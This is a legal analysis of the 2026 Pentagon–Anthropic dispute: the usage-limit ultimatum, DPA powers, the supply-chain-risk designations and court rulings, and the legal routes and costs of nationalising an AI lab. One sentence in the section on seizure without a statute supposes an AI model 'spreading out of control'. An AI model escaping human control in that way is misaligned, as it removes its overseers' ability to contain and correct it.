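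In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow every lawful use. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this a general policy in a memorandum requiring "any lawful use" terms in all the department's AI contracts within 180 days. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that lawmakers did not foresee when they wrote existing laws. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it could not accept the two restrictions.

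Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work, or he might use the DPA to make it supply Claude without the limits. He was thus threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

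Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain risk designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

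That last order could have closed the company. As *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System* (Endrias and Rozenshtein, 2026) pointed out, Anthropic runs its models in the data centres of Amazon and Google, which are large military contractors. Within a day, OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work and said that it too ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Endrias and Rozenshtein noted that OpenAI's published terms might amount to little more than "all lawful use", because they were tied to laws and policies that the government can change.

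### What the Defense Production Act allows

Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, but the act is still the most obvious way for a president to make an unwilling lab work for the government. Its main powers to compel companies are in Title I.

The most common tool is the priority order, which requires a supplier to fill a government contract before its other orders. The Pentagon routinely issues these orders, including for software.

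Title I also lets the president require any company he finds capable to accept and perform a contract, even for work it would rather refuse. A priority order, by contrast, puts the government's work ahead of other customers'.

The third power, allocation, lets the president distribute materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he thinks necessary for national defence. During the Korean War the government used it to divide aluminium and copper between military and civilian factories. James Baker, a law professor and former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, has found that presidents have barely used it since. Courts have therefore had few chances to rule on its limits.

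Title VII gives the government a milder power to demand information. President Biden used it in a 2023 order to make AI developers report on their training runs, safety tests and model weights. Republicans called this overreach, and Trump later rescinded the order. The order had still established that a president could apply the act to AI, which makes it harder for a lab to argue that the act has nothing to do with its business. But Hegseth wanted to go beyond reporting requirements and dictate what one lab supplied.

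Wilfully disobeying a Title I order is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, and an executive could also go to prison for up to a year. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher who has studied how the act applies to AI, expected Anthropic to obey under protest and immediately ask a judge to suspend the order, which a judge can do within days.

Most of these powers lapse unless Congress renews them. When Hegseth made his threat, they were due to expire in September 2026. Trump used the act again the following month to raise oil production (Jeyaretnam, 2026, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*). This implies that Congress had extended it past September, presumably for another limited period, as it has many times before. Each renewal gives Congress a chance to specify whether the act covers AI models and on what conditions.

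### Three things the government could demand

The day after the ultimatum, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) argued in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that whether the government can use the act against Anthropic depends on exactly what it orders. He later filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but in his analysis of the act he concedes a good deal to the government.

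The easiest demand to defend would be faster access to the existing model. If Anthropic lacked the computing capacity to serve all its customers, a priority order could put the Pentagon ahead of the others, and the company would have little basis for objecting. Hegseth already had the model, so such an order would not have helped him.

He wanted the same model without the contractual limits. The law is uncertain here because that could count as either an existing product on new terms or a new product.

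The government could argue that only the contract would change, since Claude's weights and abilities would stay the same. Under the act's regulations, a company may reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet its usual terms of sale, but the Commerce Department can override this. The government could also rely on the allocation power, which includes setting conditions.

Anthropic could reply that the limits are part of the service, that it sells nobody a Claude without them, and that the act does not let the president order a product that a company does not make. Some federal agencies have claimed that the act covers such products, but Baker thinks Congress would have needed to say so clearly, and it did not. The regulations also let a company refuse an order for something it does not supply, again unless Commerce directs otherwise.

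Bullock thought neither side's argument was "a slam dunk", while Rozenshtein thought the broad wording of the allocation power favoured the government. It later emerged in court that Anthropic already offered the military different terms from the public. This probably strengthens the government's case slightly, because it makes it harder to argue that any one set of terms defines the product.

The company's best argument may be the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorisation from Congress before letting officials claim vast powers under a vague statute. The Supreme Court had applied it to strike down Trump's emergency tariffs shortly before the ultimatum. Endrias and Rozenshtein point out that Chief Justice John Roberts found no exception for national-security laws, though only three justices joined that part of the ruling. The doctrine also fits the DPA less well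 than the tariff law, because Congress plainly intended the DPA to let presidents give orders to industry. The doctrine helps a company more the further an order goes beyond buying what the company already sells.

The third possible demand is for a model retrained to remove the refusals that Anthropic builds in. This looks much more like a new product. The government's best textual argument is that the DPA's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology, but courts might still resist. In 2015 and 2016 the FBI tried to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, and a magistrate judge in New York refused, finding that Congress had chosen not to grant that power. The government would have a stronger case under the DPA, which expressly allows compulsion, than the FBI had under a general law about court orders.

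Forced retraining would also raise a free-speech question. If choosing how a model responds is like editing a newspaper, an order to train it differently would make the company express views it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court accepted that some decisions by social media companies about what to show users are protected speech, but several justices doubted how far this extends to algorithms. Nobody has yet tested the argument on AI training. A lab would also find it harder to apply the argument to contract terms, which communicate little to anyone except the customer.

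### Two designations under two laws

A supply-chain risk designation shuts a supplier out, which is the opposite of what a DPA order does. Congress created the power after officials became worried that hostile states might hide faults or spying tools in equipment the government buys. Before 2026 the only publicly known use was against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity company with reported Russian ties, and it covered only contracts with the intelligence agencies.

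Hegseth designated Anthropic under two separate laws on 3 March. This is why the company had to sue in two courts.

| | Section 3252 of the defence code | Section 4713, from a 2018 procurement law |
|---|---|---|
| Whose interference counts as a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the Pentagon can do | Exclude the supplier from national-security systems, including as a subcontractor | Exclude the supplier from its information-technology contracts and subcontracts |
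| Warning to the supplier | The law requires none | Notice and a chance to reply, which officials can delay in an urgent case |
| Where the supplier can sue | An ordinary federal court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| Outcome for Anthropic | Won on 27 August | Lost on 25 September |

Neither law let Hegseth forbid contractors from dealing with Anthropic in their private business. Congress passed a separate law to impose comparable restrictions on the Chinese company Huawei.

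Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, gave the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. He also complained that the company had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. On 4 March, he emailed Amodei about a new contract and said he thought they were "very close".

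### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated unconstitutionally.

To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government said that Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term was not speech, and that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had said nothing in public.

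Lin did not believe this. The two limits had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon had praised Claude and raised no security concern. The first mention of a supply-chain risk came after the disagreement reached the newspapers, and the punishment came the day after Amodei's public statement. Michael's memorandum cited the company's public relations as a reason the risk had grown. The government had also said in a court filing that it would have worried about tampering whatever the contract allowed. Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have escaped punishment by agreeing to the terms.

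She also found that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to reply. A reply could have corrected a basic mistake in the memorandum, which claimed that Anthropic could change Claude or shut it down once it was running on a military system. The government dropped that claim during the case and argued instead that a future version might contain hidden faults. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each new version and decides whether to install it.

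Lin also did not think that Anthropic fitted the legal definition. She reasoned that an "adversary" who might "sabotage" a system acts in secret, whereas Anthropic had stated its limits openly in a contract. The law also required Hegseth to explain why milder measures would fail, and he had not done so. The obvious milder measure was to stop buying Claude, which Lin accepted he was free to do. The government did not defend the ban on contractors' private dealings and conceded that no law authorised it.

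Anthropic lost one significant argument. Lin held that the company had not shown that Trump lacked the constitutional power to order the agencies to stop using its products, although the same kind of argument had defeated Truman's seizure of the steel mills.

### The appeals ruling

The D.C. Circuit had been more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April it refused to suspend the second designation during the case, reasoning that the harm to one company weighed less than the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply during the war with Iran. At the hearing in May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the Pentagon's distrust of the supplier might be enough to justify the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

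The D.C. Circuit decided *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* on 25 September 2026. Judge Katsas, in the majority, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. Anthropic admits that it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and these restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also disputed whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Katsas concluded that the Pentagon could not be sure Claude would perform as needed.

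The law's wording helped the government. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or "otherwise manipulate" it so as to disrupt its use. On the majority's reading, this can include a supplier that builds in refusals, even if it is not an enemy of the United States.

The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company supported more AI regulation. It also held that prompt notice after the decision, with a chance to contest it, satisfied due process.

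Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She did not think the law's definition of a supply-chain risk covered Anthropic, and she had criticised Hegseth's decision at the hearing in May. Republican presidents appointed all three judges, so the split was not along party lines.

The difference between "an adversary" and "any person" explains part of the conflict between the two courts, but they also disagreed about the Pentagon's motive. Lin thought the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for speaking, while the majority thought it had responded to a refusal. On the evidence in Lin's order, her account is more convincing, because Michael's memorandum complains about the press at some length. The majority has a better case on the narrower measure before it, because keeping Claude out of the Pentagon's own systems is close to an ordinary buying decision, and judges usually leave those to the military.

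The majority's reasoning about restrictions is harder to confine to Anthropic. Every leading lab trains its models to refuse some requests, and none can fully predict what its models will do. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other models. If trained refusals and unpredictability are enough to justify a designation, the Pentagon could designate any leading lab it has a dispute with. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves other contractors uncertain for this reason.

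### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even where nobody has shown hostility or a bad motive, and that Hegseth did not give the advance notice Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points when Congress's words indicate it had other threats in mind.

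The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it. The forecast is based on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court overturned panels that had sided with the executive, which is a small sample.

Both rulings stand for now because they concern different laws. Under them, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but Hegseth cannot ban contractors from using Claude elsewhere. Other agencies cannot cut Anthropic off merely because Trump told them to.

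### Whether a supplier should have a veto

Elected leaders and the officers under them, not a company's executives, answer for military decisions. The government therefore argues that a supplier should not be able to forbid a lawful use, least of all during a war. This argument does not depend on Hegseth's insults or on Michael's mistake about how Claude works. Joel Thayer, writing for a think tank close to the administration, wrote in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

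Two incidents made the worry more concrete. According to Michael, Anthropic told the Pentagon at a meeting in December 2025 that it would have to phone the company for permission to make an exception to either limit. Later, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use, and Anthropic did not try to stop it. Still, an officer planning an operation would not want to depend on phoning a supplier for permission. Even Endrias and Rozenshtein, who thought the designation unlawful, accepted that a supplier with this kind of control can be a weak point.

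Anthropic agreed that the military makes military decisions, but argued that it should not have to sell its product for two uses it considered unsafe or undemocratic, and that the Pentagon could buy from someone else. Part of this argument is a technical judgement, and engineers who have tested a model know more than its buyer about where it fails. An aircraft manufacturer that warned against flying in certain conditions would not seem to be claiming a veto over the air force.

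The limit on surveillance is different because it rests on a view about what the law ought to forbid, and the government can fairly object that Congress should decide that. But "any lawful use" also gives the Pentagon considerable influence over the limits. Its own lawyers will usually judge what is lawful, often in secret, and some of the restrictions on autonomous weapons are department policies that it can rewrite. Rozenshtein argues that Congress should set the rules for military AI, which would have made both the company's limits and the DPA threat largely unnecessary, but Congress has not done so.

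Both sides could have had most of what they said they wanted if the Pentagon had changed supplier, because this would have freed it from Anthropic's limits without Anthropic having to drop them.

### Control without ownership

The government had more success with other labs than with Anthropic. By late February, several had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted them for classified work too. These labs may have had no objection to the terms, but any that had watched Anthropic's treatment would also have had good reason to avoid the same dispute. Baker has observed that having a power is sometimes "sufficient leverage to achieve a result" without using it.

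The pressure failed with Anthropic. Hegseth had said that the military must have unrestricted access to Claude, but his decision to designate the company led to Claude's removal. A designation can drive a supplier away without compelling it to hand over anything. Only the Defense Production Act could have compelled Anthropic to supply the model on his terms, and the government would then have had to defend the weakest parts of the act in court.

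The government also found it hard to do without Anthropic. In April, weeks after the designation, White House officials were discussing how to work with the company on its new Mythos model, and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had reportedly begun using it. A government that depends on a few labs cannot easily carry out a threat to stop dealing with one of them.

Endrias and Rozenshtein called Hegseth's approach "closer to the beginning of a partial nationalization" of the industry, in which the government takes the technology or else destroys the company. That describes what Hegseth announced more accurately than what happened, since the government took no property and Anthropic's revenue kept growing after Lin's first order. If Amazon and Google had obeyed Hegseth literally, Anthropic would have lost its computing power within days, and its investors could have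 lost nearly everything without the state buying or seizing any shares. Anthropic estimated that losing all its business with federal agencies and defence contractors would cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

Government ownership would have given Hegseth what he asked for in February. The head of a state-owned lab could have deleted the two limits with a memorandum, without using the DPA or a designation. Managers who disagreed could have resigned, but would have had little chance of suing. Anthropic could sue because it was a separate company with its own rights and enough money to risk losing a customer. Its lawsuit also made public the emails and the memorandum that show how the Pentagon reached its decision.

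## What American law would require for a takeover today

Suppose a president decides the government must control a particular frontier lab, and the lab refuses to sell. The lab is a privately owned American company. It rents most of its compute from two cloud companies, and foreign investors own a few per cent of its shares. The president wants the model weights, the research staff and enough compute to train the next model.

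The outcome would depend mostly on whether Congress has authorised the takeover. If it has, courts will usually let the government keep what it takes, and the owners can sue only for money. If it has not, a judge can order officials to give the lab back, as judges did with the steel mills in 1952. The president's lawyers would therefore look for an existing law to rely on, but none is well suited to taking over this kind of company.

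### Buying the lab

In an agreed purchase, the government would acquire everything the company owns, including its contracts. Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where a merger needs the approval of the directors and of shareholders with a majority of the votes. The government could also buy shares from investors without the directors' approval. Buying Anthropic's shares this way became easier on 19 November 2026, when the company listed on the stock market.

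Buying ordinary shares might not give the government control, however. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blog post on Anthropic's prospectus, concludes that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely through a special class of share. If so, a government that bought every share on the market would still need the founders' agreement.

A takeover would also require legislation from Congress. Agencies cannot spend money that Congress has not appropriated, and a 1945 law, the Government Corporation Control Act, forbids them to acquire a company as an arm of government unless a statute specifically allows it. The laws the administration has used to take minority stakes do not clearly allow this. The U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), a bill to renew the Defense Production Act (DPA), would rule out a takeover through share purchases under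 the DPA. The version a committee reported in April would keep the government's total holding in any company below 15 per cent when it makes such purchases. Officials would first have to tell Congress that the company could not raise the money privately on reasonable terms. Anthropic, which sold about $81 billion of shares in November, would not meet that condition.

Owners who refuse to sell can block this route unless the government can threaten them with something worse, as Cripps could with Power Jets.

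### A new Act of Congress

Congress could take the lab by eminent domain, the government's power to acquire private property without the owner's consent. The Fifth Amendment requires that the property be taken for public use and that the owner receive just compensation. Courts interpret "public use" broadly. In *Kelo v. New London* (2005), the Supreme Court let a city take people's homes for a private redevelopment scheme, so national defence would easily qualify.

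An act of Congress is the only route that could reach everything the president wants except the staff. It could transfer the shares, weights, patents and leases, and could take data centres from the cloud companies. In a modern precedent from the 1970s, Congress made Penn Central and other bankrupt railways hand over their lines to Conrail, a new government-backed company, mostly in exchange for Conrail's own shares. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1974 because the railways could sue the government for any shortfall in compensation. Conrail took over in April 1976, and the government settled with Penn Central for about $2.1 billion almost five years later. The owners of a profitable lab would have more to lose than those of a bankrupt railway, and would probably fight harder.

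Congress could also make the transfer immediate. A 1931 law lets the government become the owner of land it condemns on the day it deposits its own estimate of the price with a court, before any trial about the value. A deposit of more than $1 trillion would be hard to fund, but the Constitution allows the government to pay afterwards if owners have a reliable way to get their money.

A law that named a single lab would face another objection, that the Constitution bars Congress from punishing a particular person by statute. Richard Nixon raised this objection against a 1974 act that took his presidential papers and tapes, but the Supreme Court ruled against him in 1977 because Congress had a legitimate reason to preserve them. A law that covered every lab above some level of capability would be less open to this objection, though it would cost far more.

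Such a bill would normally take many months and need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. Congress can move much faster when it is frightened. In March 1933 it passed the Emergency Banking Act in a day.

### The laws for seizing plants

Two older mobilisation laws still let a president seize private plants. One is section 18 of the Military Selective Service Act, the law on the military draft. The section dates from 1948, and Truman could have used it against the steel mills but did not. Under the current text, *Utilization of industry* in the U.S. Code, the president can order "articles or materials" that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces or the old Atomic Energy Commission, and the company must put that order ahead of all others. If the company refuses, or if it cannot agree on a price and will not supply the goods at one to be set later, the president may immediately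 seize its plant, mine or other facility and run it to make the goods. The owner gets a fair rent, and a manager who wilfully disobeys can go to prison for up to three years.

Orders above $25 million need advance notice to the armed services committees of both houses, followed by 60 days in which Congress is in session. The count excludes longer recesses and restarts after a final adjournment. If notice were sent in early December 2026, the order could not take effect before March 2027. Either house may pass a resolution against the order during the wait, but it probably would not bind the president, because the Supreme Court ruled against single-house vetoes in 1983. The waiting period probably would still be binding. A president could avoid the delay by ordering less than $25 million of work, since refusing even a small order can lead to a seizure.

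The larger difficulty is that a lab does not fit the wording of section 18. In 2015 a federal appeals court held in *ClearCorrect v. ITC* that "articles" in a trade law meant physical things, not data sent over the internet. A judge might read the word in section 18 the same way. A model that the lab sells to the public is also hard to describe as something procured exclusively for the armed forces, although a version built for classified networks might qualify. And section 18 allows the government to take possession only of the company's own facilities. Soldiers could occupy the lab's offices and use whatever computers were there, but shareholders would keep their shares and cloud companies would keep their data centres.

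The other law, in the U.S. Code's *Industrial mobilization*, applies only "in time of war or when war is imminent". It has no spending threshold and no waiting period. The president can order a company to supply any necessary product of a type it makes or could make, and can seize its plant if it refuses. The plant must be equipped to make weapons or "necessary supplies for the armed forces", or be easy to convert for that purpose. The owner is again entitled to a fair rental.

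A court might accept an undeclared conflict, such as the 2026 war with Iran, as a time of war, but it would have more trouble accepting a research office as a manufacturing plant. Judges interpreted such terms flexibly in the Second World War, as in the Montgomery Ward appeal. In *Ken-Rad Tube & Lamp Corp., Owensboro, Ky. v. Badeau* (1944), a federal judge in the Western District of Kentucky upheld the Army's seizure of two companies that made radio tubes. Roosevelt's order had cited a threatened stoppage, the 1940 draft act and his own constitutional powers.

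Judges today read statutes more strictly, particularly when the stakes are high enough for the major questions doctrine to apply. In *Is Mobilization a Major Question?*, Pentagon official Evan Ward (2025) uses past Supreme Court rulings to roughly estimate that threshold. Ward suggests that a measure costing $50 billion might trigger the doctrine, and notes that the court called the effect of a plan costing about $500 billion "staggering". Ward admits that this oversimplifies the cases, but the leading labs are worth several times $500 billion.

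The government's best reply is that Congress, in these two laws, plainly authorised it to seize plants for a limited purpose and pay rent. That argument is strong if the government occupies a lab briefly to obtain a specific military product, but weak if it tries to run the lab's whole research programme for years.

### The requisition power that lapsed

The original DPA came closer to authorising a takeover. Title II of the 1950 act let the president requisition equipment, supplies, materials and facilities for national defence if the need was immediate and he had exhausted other ways of getting them on fair terms. The government set the price. An owner who thought it too low received 75 per cent at once and could sue for the rest.

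Congress let the title expire in 1953 and formally repealed it in 2009. Calls to take over the labs under the DPA, such as Ackerman's, therefore rely on a power the act no longer contains. The House renewal bill would reuse the title's number for the part of the act on loans, purchases and subsidies, but it would not restore the power.

Congress could revive the old title with a short bill, which might be easier to pass than a law designed to nationalise a company. The bill would need to add model weights to the list of property, because lawmakers in 1950 were thinking of machines and metal. The revived title would still not transfer the company's shares.

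### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president act within hours. The president must first declare a national emergency over an unusual threat that comes largely from abroad, and China's theft of a lab's model weights would probably qualify. The president may then block or regulate dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest".

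The lab's foreign investors give the president some legal grounds to act. OpenAI has foreign investors too. *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026) reported that investors from the United Arab Emirates and the American firm Coatue were to lead a round of up to $30 billion. Even if the Emirati investors had supplied all of it, they would have received only 2.4 per cent of the company.

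The president could certainly freeze the foreigners' shares, so that they could not vote, sell or collect dividends, but the government would gain no votes of its own. To extend the freeze to the model weights, its lawyers would have to argue that someone with 2 per cent of the shares has an interest in everything the company owns. Under ordinary company law, shareholders do not own a company's assets, but sanctions cases give the argument more support. In 2002 an appeals court let the Treasury freeze the funds of an American charity, Global Relief Foundation, on the ground that foreigners had a beneficial interest in them. A court would probably still hesitate to apply that reasoning to a company with mostly American owners, since almost every large listed company has some foreign shareholders.

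A freeze also doesn't change who owns the property. The act lets a president confiscate property only during armed hostilities or after an attack, and only from foreigners who took part in or helped with the fighting or the attack. That power doesn't cover friendly Gulf investors, who have done neither.

Freezing all of the lab's assets would still give the president great power over it. The lab could not pay its staff or its cloud bills without a licence from the Treasury, which could attach conditions. Recent rulings suggest that judges would scrutinise such a freeze closely. In 2020 two courts suspended parts of Trump's ban on TikTok because the International Emergency Economic Powers Act protects the exchange of "informational materials", and the Supreme Court later ruled against the emergency tariffs that Trump had imposed under the same act.

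### An order with no statute

If the president sent officials to take over a lab and cited his powers as commander in chief, he would be relying on an argument that the U.S. Supreme Court rejected in the 1952 steel seizure case.

A president who seized an AI lab without authorisation from Congress would be in a weaker position than Truman in one respect. Since 1952 Congress has ended the DPA's requisition power and kept two seizure laws with strict conditions. Under Jackson's test, which asks what Congress has done about the subject, a judge would probably conclude that Congress does not want presidents to seize companies in any other way. The president could answer that nobody in Congress was thinking about AI when it passed these laws. That argument might persuade a judge if a model were spreading out of control and the lab refused to help, but it would be much less convincing if the purpose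 of the seizure were to get ahead of China.

An unlawful seizure might achieve much of its purpose before a court could stop it, because officials could copy the weights on the first afternoon. Judge Lin suspended the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic 23 days after Hegseth designated the company, and a judge would probably act faster if soldiers occupied a lab's offices. Even so, a lab that won in court would have to trust the government to delete every copy of the weights, a problem that did not arise when the steel mills were returned to their owners.

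### What the owners could claim

When the government takes property lawfully, it owes the fair market value, which is what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller on the day of the taking. For a listed company, judges would start with the share price. They ignore changes in value that the takeover caused, so the government could not lower a lab's price by threatening a takeover first.

Most large claims go to the U.S. Court of Federal Claims, which hears suits for money against the government. A judge decides the amount without a jury, and interest runs from the day of the taking. The Treasury pays the judgments from a permanent fund created in 1956, after the steel case, so Congress does not have to approve the money each time. That weakens Justice Douglas's argument in that case that only Congress could authorise a seizure because only Congress could pay for it.

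The owners' rights are less certain if the government takes only information. Musser (2026), a law student who used to research AI policy at Georgetown University, writes in the Lawfare article *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that trade secrecy is the only kind of intellectual property that protects model weights. A mathematical process produces the weights, so they have no human author and no copyright, and patents do not cover abstract ideas or general know-how.

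The Supreme Court decided in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment. Pesticide makers had to give test data to the Environmental Protection Agency, which used it to approve competitors' products. The court treated this use as a taking for the years in which the law had promised the companies secrecy. Such a promise could matter to AI labs, which already lend models to the government for testing. If officials agreed to use a model only for tests and then kept a copy for intelligence work, the lab would have a claim much like Monsanto's.

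Courts have seldom applied the ruling since, and they disagree about how to apply it. One approach is to ask whether the government has destroyed all of the property's economic value. Another is to weigh how much value the owner lost, what the owner could reasonably have expected and how closely the government's action resembles an ordinary seizure of property. When Massachusetts tried to make tobacco companies disclose their ingredients, a federal appeals court ruled against the state, but the two judges in the majority disagreed about which of these tests the state had failed.

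Musser also points out that governments sometimes owe nothing for property they take in an emergency. In the usual example, the Army destroyed oil depots in Manila in 1941 to keep them from the Japanese, and the Supreme Court refused the owners compensation. On that reasoning, the government might owe nothing if it deleted a lab's weights when thieves were about to get them, but it would have to pay if it used the weights itself.

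### The price of OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI raised $11 billion in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, below the $1.4 trillion it had hoped for (Ehsan, 2026).

Anthropic's price would depend heavily on the date of the takeover. Its shares closed at $97.17 on their first day, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). That implies roughly 18 billion shares. The share price fell to $73.85 on 25 November and rose to $121.04 by 3 December, according to the Chinese technology site 快科技's *Anthropic上演大反转* (2026). At that share count, the company's value rose from about $1.33 trillion to $2.18 trillion in six trading days, so a government would have owed about $850 billion more on the later date.

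Even the number of shares could be disputed. 快科技 valued the company at less than $1 trillion at its low, which implies a much smaller share count. That count probably leaves out shares that some employees and investors have yet to receive, and those people would want compensation too.

At the latest prices, buying both labs would cost about $3.4 trillion, more than three years of US defence spending at roughly $1 trillion a year. Shareholders in an agreed takeover also usually expect a premium of perhaps 30 per cent over the market price, which would add about $650 billion for Anthropic alone.

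The government would get the company's assets, including the $131 billion in cash that Mowshowitz says Anthropic had in October. It would also take on the company's commitments to buy roughly $800 billion of compute. If it took only the weights and left Anthropic with those commitments, the company would probably go bankrupt, and the cloud companies might then recover very little. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the Supreme Court denied compensation to a steel maker's customer whose valuable supply contract had become worthless when the government requisitioned the steel maker's output.

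### A copy of the weights, or control for a year

Taking a copy of the weights would be far cheaper, because the lab would keep the originals and go on selling access to them. It would lose only the right to keep everyone else out. Nixon's papers are a comparable case. The government let him consult and copy them, but an appeals court still found a taking in 1992 because he could no longer decide who else saw them. His estate settled for $18 million in 2000.

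A court might set the price at what the government would have paid for a licence. The Pentagon's 2025 agreement with Anthropic works out at up to $100 million a year for restricted use of its model. A lab could reasonably ask for much more if the government also studied the weights to train its own model. If the copy leaked, or officials gave it to competitors, the damages could reach the profits the lab would have made before its next model replaced this one. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, with an adjusted operating margin of 11 per cent. Six months of profit at that rate would be about $3.7 billion.

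Compensation for a year of control is harder to calculate. The leading case is *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951), about a small company whose mine the government ran for five and a half months in 1943 to prevent a strike. Officials said they had taken control only on paper, but the Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that this was a real taking. Four of the five justices in the majority thought that a government that runs a business must bear its losses, as any owner would. The fifth, Stanley Reed, would have made it pay only for losses its own decisions had caused. The award was $2,241.26, the cost of a wage increase the government had imposed, because that was all the lower court had granted.

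Under either view, a government that cut a lab's revenue by suspending its products would owe the company for the loss. In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the Army had taken over a laundry in Omaha for more than three years, leaving the company unable to serve its customers. The Supreme Court said the company could claim for the customers it had lost as well as for rent. AI customers can switch to another lab's model in days, so lost customers might account for the largest part of the compensation.

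A year's rent would be about $7.4 billion if it were based on Anthropic's latest operating profit. But investors have valued the company for its growth, and if a court gave them a 10 per cent return on $2.18 trillion, the rent would be $218 billion.

| What the government takes | How a court might price it | Cost | Share of annual defence spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both labs | Latest valuations | $3.43 trillion | 343% |
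| Anthropic | Share price on 3 December | $2.18 trillion | 218% |
| OpenAI | November funding round | $1.25 trillion | 125% |
| Anthropic for one year | 10% return on its market value | $218 billion, plus any lost customers | 22% |
| Anthropic for one year | Current operating profit | $7.4 billion, plus any lost customers | 0.7% |
| A copy of Anthropic's weights | Licence fee like the 2025 agreement | $100 million a year | 0.01% |

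Cost therefore favours the most limited forms of control. A president who only wanted to study a dangerous model, or use it for military purposes, would have little financial reason to buy the company.

### Staff and rented compute

None of these routes would let the government keep a lab's staff against their will. The Thirteenth Amendment forbids involuntary servitude, so researchers could resign the day after a takeover. The main exception is military service. Section 18 is part of the draft law, but the president's power to draft people under that law ended in 1973, and Congress would have to restore it before the government could conscript AI researchers. A full buyout might even encourage employees to leave, because many hold shares in their lab and the government would have to pay them the market price whether or not they stayed.

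Rented compute is an easier problem, because the government can pay cloud companies for it or compel them to supply it. If the government bought the lab's shares, the leases would normally continue, although a cloud company might have the right to cancel when the owner changed. If it seized only the lab's premises, it would have to arrange its own access to compute. A priority order under the DPA could put a government training run ahead of the cloud companies' other customers. To take the data centres themselves, the government would need a new law or a further seizure, and it would have to compensate their owners as well.

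### How quickly it could happen

| Route | Possible within days | Likely to take months or longer |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed purchase | An offer and talks | Shareholder approval, and a law to authorise and fund the purchase |
| New Act of Congress | Passage and transfer of title in an extreme emergency | Ordinary passage; years of litigation over the price |
| Section 18 | An order below $25 million, then possession if the lab refuses | Notice to Congress for a larger order |
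| The wartime seizure law | An order and possession, if war has begun or is imminent | A final ruling on whether a lab counts as a plant |
| The DPA's requisition power | Nothing | A new law to restore it |
| Emergency economic powers | A declaration and a freeze | A final ruling on whether the freeze can cover the lab's own assets |
| Order with no statute | Physical control and a copy of the weights | A final ruling, though the steel case took only eight weeks |

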